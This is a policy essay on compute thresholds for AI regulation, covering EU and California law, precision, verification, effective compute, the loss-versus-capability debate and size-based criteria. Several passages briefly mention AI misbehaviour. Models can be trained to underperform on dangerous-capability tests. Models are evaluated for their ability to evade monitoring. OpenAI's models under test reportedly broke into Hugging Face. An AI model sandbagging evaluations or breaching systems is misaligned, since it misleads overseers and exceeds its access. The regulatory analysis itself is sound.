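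Some of the gaps have legal remedies. The EU's cumulative count already includes fine-tuning before release, and a legislature could extend it to the compute behind a reused model. Officials could also monitor training runs somewhat below the threshold for signs that companies are splitting up their work. Neither remedy deals with inference, which happens largely after release and depends on how customers use the model. Developers can't easily do without compute, but they can stay under a particular limit on training compute more easily than the paper suggests.

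### Counting and forecasting

Pistillo and colleagues call compute objective because it is a count of mathematical operations and can be compared across different hardware. Apart from the disagreement over which training stages to include, the main difficulty is that not all operations are equal.

Chips can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, and a developer can use lower precision for much of the training if the model still learns well. According to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic runs 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with about twice as fast on older chips. The same Rubin chips running for the same time could perform more than four times as many operations in 8-bit without producing a model that is four times better. SB 53 doesn't adjust for precision, so a developer could be over the threshold using 8-bit but under it using 16-bit for the same time on the same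 chips.

A technical standard could correct this flaw in the unit. A count of operations would still be more objective than a test score. Benchmark scores can rise because the questions were in the training data, or change with slight rewording of a prompt, and two teams of experts probing the same model may reach different conclusions. Two people counting operations from the same records should get nearly the same number if they agree on what to include.

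The strongest practical claim is that developers know their compute in advance. Before a large training run, a company has to reserve chips and decide on the size of the model and its dataset, and those decisions determine most of the compute it will use. It can then arrange security and tests while the model is still in training, which is more notice than any capability test can give.

One complication is that training no longer has a clear end. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both continuing to pre-train existing models while releasing improved versions. A model might start with a budget of 7 × 10^25 operations and pass 10^26 two versions later. The law can deal with this by requiring developers to keep a running total of compute, as Europe does. The larger limitation is that a developer can use a compute forecast to decide when to start looking for danger, but not to predict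 how dangerous the model will be. Early notice also has little value if the law imposes its main duties only at release.

### Who can check the number

Pistillo and colleagues say outsiders could verify compute after training. Cloud providers already bill customers by the chip-hour, and a few large providers dominate the market, so officials could compare a developer's reported compute with its provider's records. Researchers have also proposed building verification mechanisms into the chips.

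The public depends largely on what companies disclose, because the formulas for estimating compute need inputs that the leading American companies no longer publish for their best models. Nesov had estimated that an earlier Opus model took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement, he reworked his assumptions around a figure four times lower. An error of that size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of any threshold now in use. McCandlish's figure is itself self-reported.

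Regulators could check a developer's compute figure if they can see its billing records and training logs. The Commission can now demand such information in Europe. A developer that owns its data centres is harder to check because no outside supplier bills it. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they say. Compute is easier to audit than capability, but this helps little if the regulator simply accepts the company's figure.

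### Sparing small developers

The last claim is that the burden of regulation falls on companies that can afford it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million to develop, and researchers put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at between $70 million and $290 million. A company that can pay for a training run that expensive can also pay for a compliance department.

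The protection weakens as compute prices fall. At $2 per H100 chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a cost condition, as SB 1047 did.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that low compute is poor evidence that a developer is small, even though high compute is good evidence that it is rich. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, then a threshold intended to exempt universities and start-ups also exempted most of the models released by one of the world's leading AI companies. A compute threshold alone cannot distinguish developers that can't afford more compute from those that are efficient enough to need less.

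## Setting, revising and supplementing the threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* does not recommend a particular number of FLOP. The right number depends on which models legislators want to cover, what compliance will cost, and whether other criteria can narrow the group.

### Choosing the number

Policymakers can set the threshold at the level of today's leading models, as the EU did with 10^25 FLOP, which covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They can also set it above every existing model, at 10^26 or even 10^27 FLOP, so that it applies only to future systems, whose abilities nobody has yet seen. Biden's order and SB 1047 followed this approach. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, no known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4.

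A fixed threshold does not keep matching the category of models that legislators meant it to cover. The European threshold is now well below the compute used to train frontier models, while 10^26 falls somewhere among the leading models. A much lower threshold would cover hundreds more models and create more work for regulators and developers. Pistillo and colleagues thought this unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

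Legislators can also use tiers. For example, they could require notification at 10^25 FLOP, independent tests at 10^26 and a permit at 10^27. The developer of a harmless model in the lowest tier would then only have to submit a form, and very few companies would need a permit. But each tier adds another threshold that can go out of date and that developers can try to stay under.

Post-training enhancement is a reason to set any of these numbers lower. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning a threshold below the level at which the danger is expected. In its simplest form:

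threshold = compute at which an unenhanced model becomes a concern ÷ expected gain from enhancement

Suppose legislators are worried about the abilities of an unenhanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If enhancement can add the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, the threshold should be 10^25 FLOP. The article's range of 5 to 30 times would put it between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The drawback is that the lower threshold also covers models that nobody enhances.

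A threshold still needs a buffer even when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, as they do in Europe and California. A developer might use 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 10^24 for enhancements that improve the model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The official count would rise by only 10%.

Pistillo and colleagues add that open-source models may need a lower threshold for some duties. Anyone can train them further, and the developer cannot withdraw them after release. The buffer would have to allow for the best enhancement that anyone might find, including people more skilled than the original developer.

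### A lower threshold for biology

Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The lower threshold was meant to cover small specialised models that a general threshold misses. Applying it also required regulators to know what was in the training data, which is harder to check than compute because a cloud provider's bill shows chip-hours but not the data processed.

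The word "primarily" causes a further problem. A dataset might contain 600 billion letters of DNA and 400 billion tokens of ordinary text. If the developer treats each letter as a token, 60% of the dataset is biological. If it groups six letters into a token, the DNA makes up only 100 billion tokens, or 20% of the dataset. The same data could therefore count as primarily biological or not, depending on a technical choice that has little to do with danger.

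The share of biological data is also a poor measure for models trained on mixed data. A very large general model could learn from more biological data than a specialised one, even if that data made up far less than half of its training data. Regulators could instead set an absolute amount, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it is hard to say how much biological data should bring a model within scope.

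### Keeping the number current

Pistillo and colleagues want legislators to let regulators amend the threshold. Biden's order gave this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Act gives it to the European Commission. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047) would have given it to a state agency. If the agency had not adopted a new definition by January 2027, the original would have stayed in force. The bill's dollar amounts would have risen automatically with inflation, but it had no similar adjustment for better algorithms.

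By contrast, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. California can therefore lower its threshold only through new legislation, even now that Anthropic has disclosed how many of its models are below it.

Delegation does not guarantee that a regulator will update the threshold, as the Commission's unchanged threshold shows, or that it will do so quickly. A US federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues the final version. Congress could authorise interim or direct final rules, which let the agency take comments after issuing the rule. This would suit a technical change to a reporting threshold, but it would be harder to justify for a permit requirement, because a company might have to stop training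 before it could object.

The other remedy is a scheduled review. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Every agency surveyed said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and agencies with a fixed review interval were more likely to carry out reviews. A review could also lead to a higher threshold, or none, if models of a given size prove safe or protective measures improve.

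### Effective compute and pretraining loss

A threshold in "effective compute" would adjust for better algorithms in the way that economists adjust prices for inflation:

effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

If efficiency doubles every nine months, it rises 16-fold in three years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 2023 efficiency would then apply to any model trained in 2026 with more than about 6 × 10^24 actual operations. If efficiency triples every year, the gain is 27-fold and the threshold falls to about 4 × 10^24. Regulators would have to choose between such estimates, and Pistillo and colleagues say there is no agreed method for doing so.

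Effective compute is difficult to measure because efficiency has to be measured against some result. Researchers choose a performance metric and calculate how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same score, and the answer may differ between predicting text and writing software. An industry average would also understate the effective compute of an unusually efficient developer, which Anthropic believes itself to be. Regulators could measure each company's efficiency separately, but they would need performance results for its models, and would then have less reason to convert those results back into FLOP. Effective compute also would not reflect improvements in protective measures.

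OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for shared safety standards informed by one such result, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

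Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits and not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would be stricter than a filter, but the same measure, perplexity, could also be used as a filter. Its main advantage over compute is that better training methods reduce the loss, so an efficient developer cannot avoid notice just by using fewer operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity for this reason.

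Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these comparisons.

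Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. A company could avoid the limit with almost no downside by adjusting its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

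Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI therefore has no definite equivalent at Anthropic. Regulators could make losses more comparable by testing every model on the same hidden text and scoring it per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. Even then, loss would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, and infers that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training. A threshold that counts only pre-training compute would also miss gains made after pre-training.

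### Testing what models can do

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All of these require capability evaluations. Pistillo and colleagues raise five objections to relying on such evaluations to decide which models the law covers, though some of these objections are weaker in 2026 than when they wrote.

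Capabilities are still hard to measure. Testers need specialist knowledge, and perhaps secret information, to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A successful test proves that the ability exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points out that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has remained useful.

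The lack of a standard method is less of an obstacle than it was, because the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different companies on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the index to track progress. But Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 has an uncertainty range of roughly 151.5 to 158.4, so if a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could be confident whether the model was above or below it. The index also measures general ability, while a regulator may care about a single dangerous skill.

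Outside verification has improved most. Pistillo and colleagues wrote that developers were reluctant to give evaluators enough access, but the European Commission can now evaluate models itself. California's governor has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. OpenAI is also working with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on a pilot towards embedding evaluators in the company, according to a notice published with Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). These arrangements are new, and Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

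A developer could game known tests of dangerous abilities by training a model to do badly on them, and an evaluator could choose methods that favour a client. Rules on auditors' independence address only the second problem. Developers can also manipulate compute figures, but an inspector can check those against records.

The last objection is that tests are expensive and come late. Cost matters for universities and small companies, but much less for a developer that spends $100 million on a training run. Any test of a finished model comes late. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so officials who wait for the results may act too late. Officials can ask for tests during training, as California now proposes, but they still need to decide beforehand which developers must run them.

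Compute remains the better tool for that decision, as Pistillo and colleagues argue, and the tests can follow. They also see evaluation as a separate route into regulation, as when the Commission designates a model below 10^25. The weakness of this route is that nobody has to test a model below the threshold, so the evidence must come from independent researchers, users or an accident. It therefore works better for models that the public can use than for those that a company keeps to itself.

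### Regulating the company

A law can select companies instead of classifying models one at a time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training and the properties of the model, according to Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance*. A company knows its revenue before it starts training, and accountants already check the figure. Duties on the company can also cover its security and its internal use of models, and no one has to decide when a continually updated model has crossed a threshold.

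Revenue, however, indicates what a company can afford but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Legislators first added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. They later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

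Other measures of size would cover new laboratories with rich investors but few sales. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and annual AI research spending above $500 million. It also includes a compute threshold of 10^26, which a commission could adjust, and a separate capability requirement. Research spending is probably the most useful of these size measures, because it reflects what a laboratory can build better than revenue does and is less volatile than a valuation.

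A law's coverage also depends on how it combines the criteria. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a rich company that trains efficiently can avoid them. If either criterion were enough, the law would cover that company's models, but also those of large companies that do no frontier work. Combining a lower compute threshold with a size condition is a compromise.

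A federal bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the leading models were already at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

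Sacks's objection is sound against a threshold that applies to every developer, because compute gets cheaper and the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small firms. It is much weaker if the duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that tripled its sales every year would take a little over two years to reach $500 million, by which time it could afford to comply. His comparison with the frontier has also become less convincing. Four days after he made it, Anthropic disclosed that some models that had advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

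California's November recommendations leave their scope open. The Governor proposes baseline standards for all AI companies but also describes the plan as independent oversight of "powerful AI models". If the testing duty applied to all AI companies, a firm that trains a simple spam filter would need independent checks throughout development. Legislators will probably want a narrower rule, whether they base it on compute, company size or capability. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

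The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A bill announced in December takes up this idea and would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power they can devote to such work, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Ranking laboratories avoids a fixed FLOP threshold that goes out of date. But a company's rank depends on its rivals, so it may not be able to tell on its own whether the law applies.

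### Three models under five rules

Three hypothetical models illustrate the choices. A large company trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains another with 2 × 10^25. A third developer uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model almost entirely on biological sequences, and the model has no use outside biology.

| Rule | Large company's model | Start-up's model | Biology model |
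|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10^25 | Covered | Covered, unless rebutted | Missed |
| Threshold of 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Biological rule in the revoked order, 10^23 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Capability test | Covered if testers find a dangerous ability | Covered if testers find a dangerous ability | Covered only if testers look for biological dangers |

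The start-up's model is difficult to classify because it may be as capable as the large company's if its training methods are three times as efficient. A condition based on company size would then exempt the model only to spare the start-up the cost of compliance. Legislators could instead require every developer above 10^25 FLOP to notify the government and reserve the heavier duties for large companies. The start-up would have to file a form, and officials would know about the model and could decide whether to test it.

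Adding the biological rule would cover the third model if its developer reported the training data honestly. A similar model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be below every compute threshold in the table, and only a capability test could identify it.
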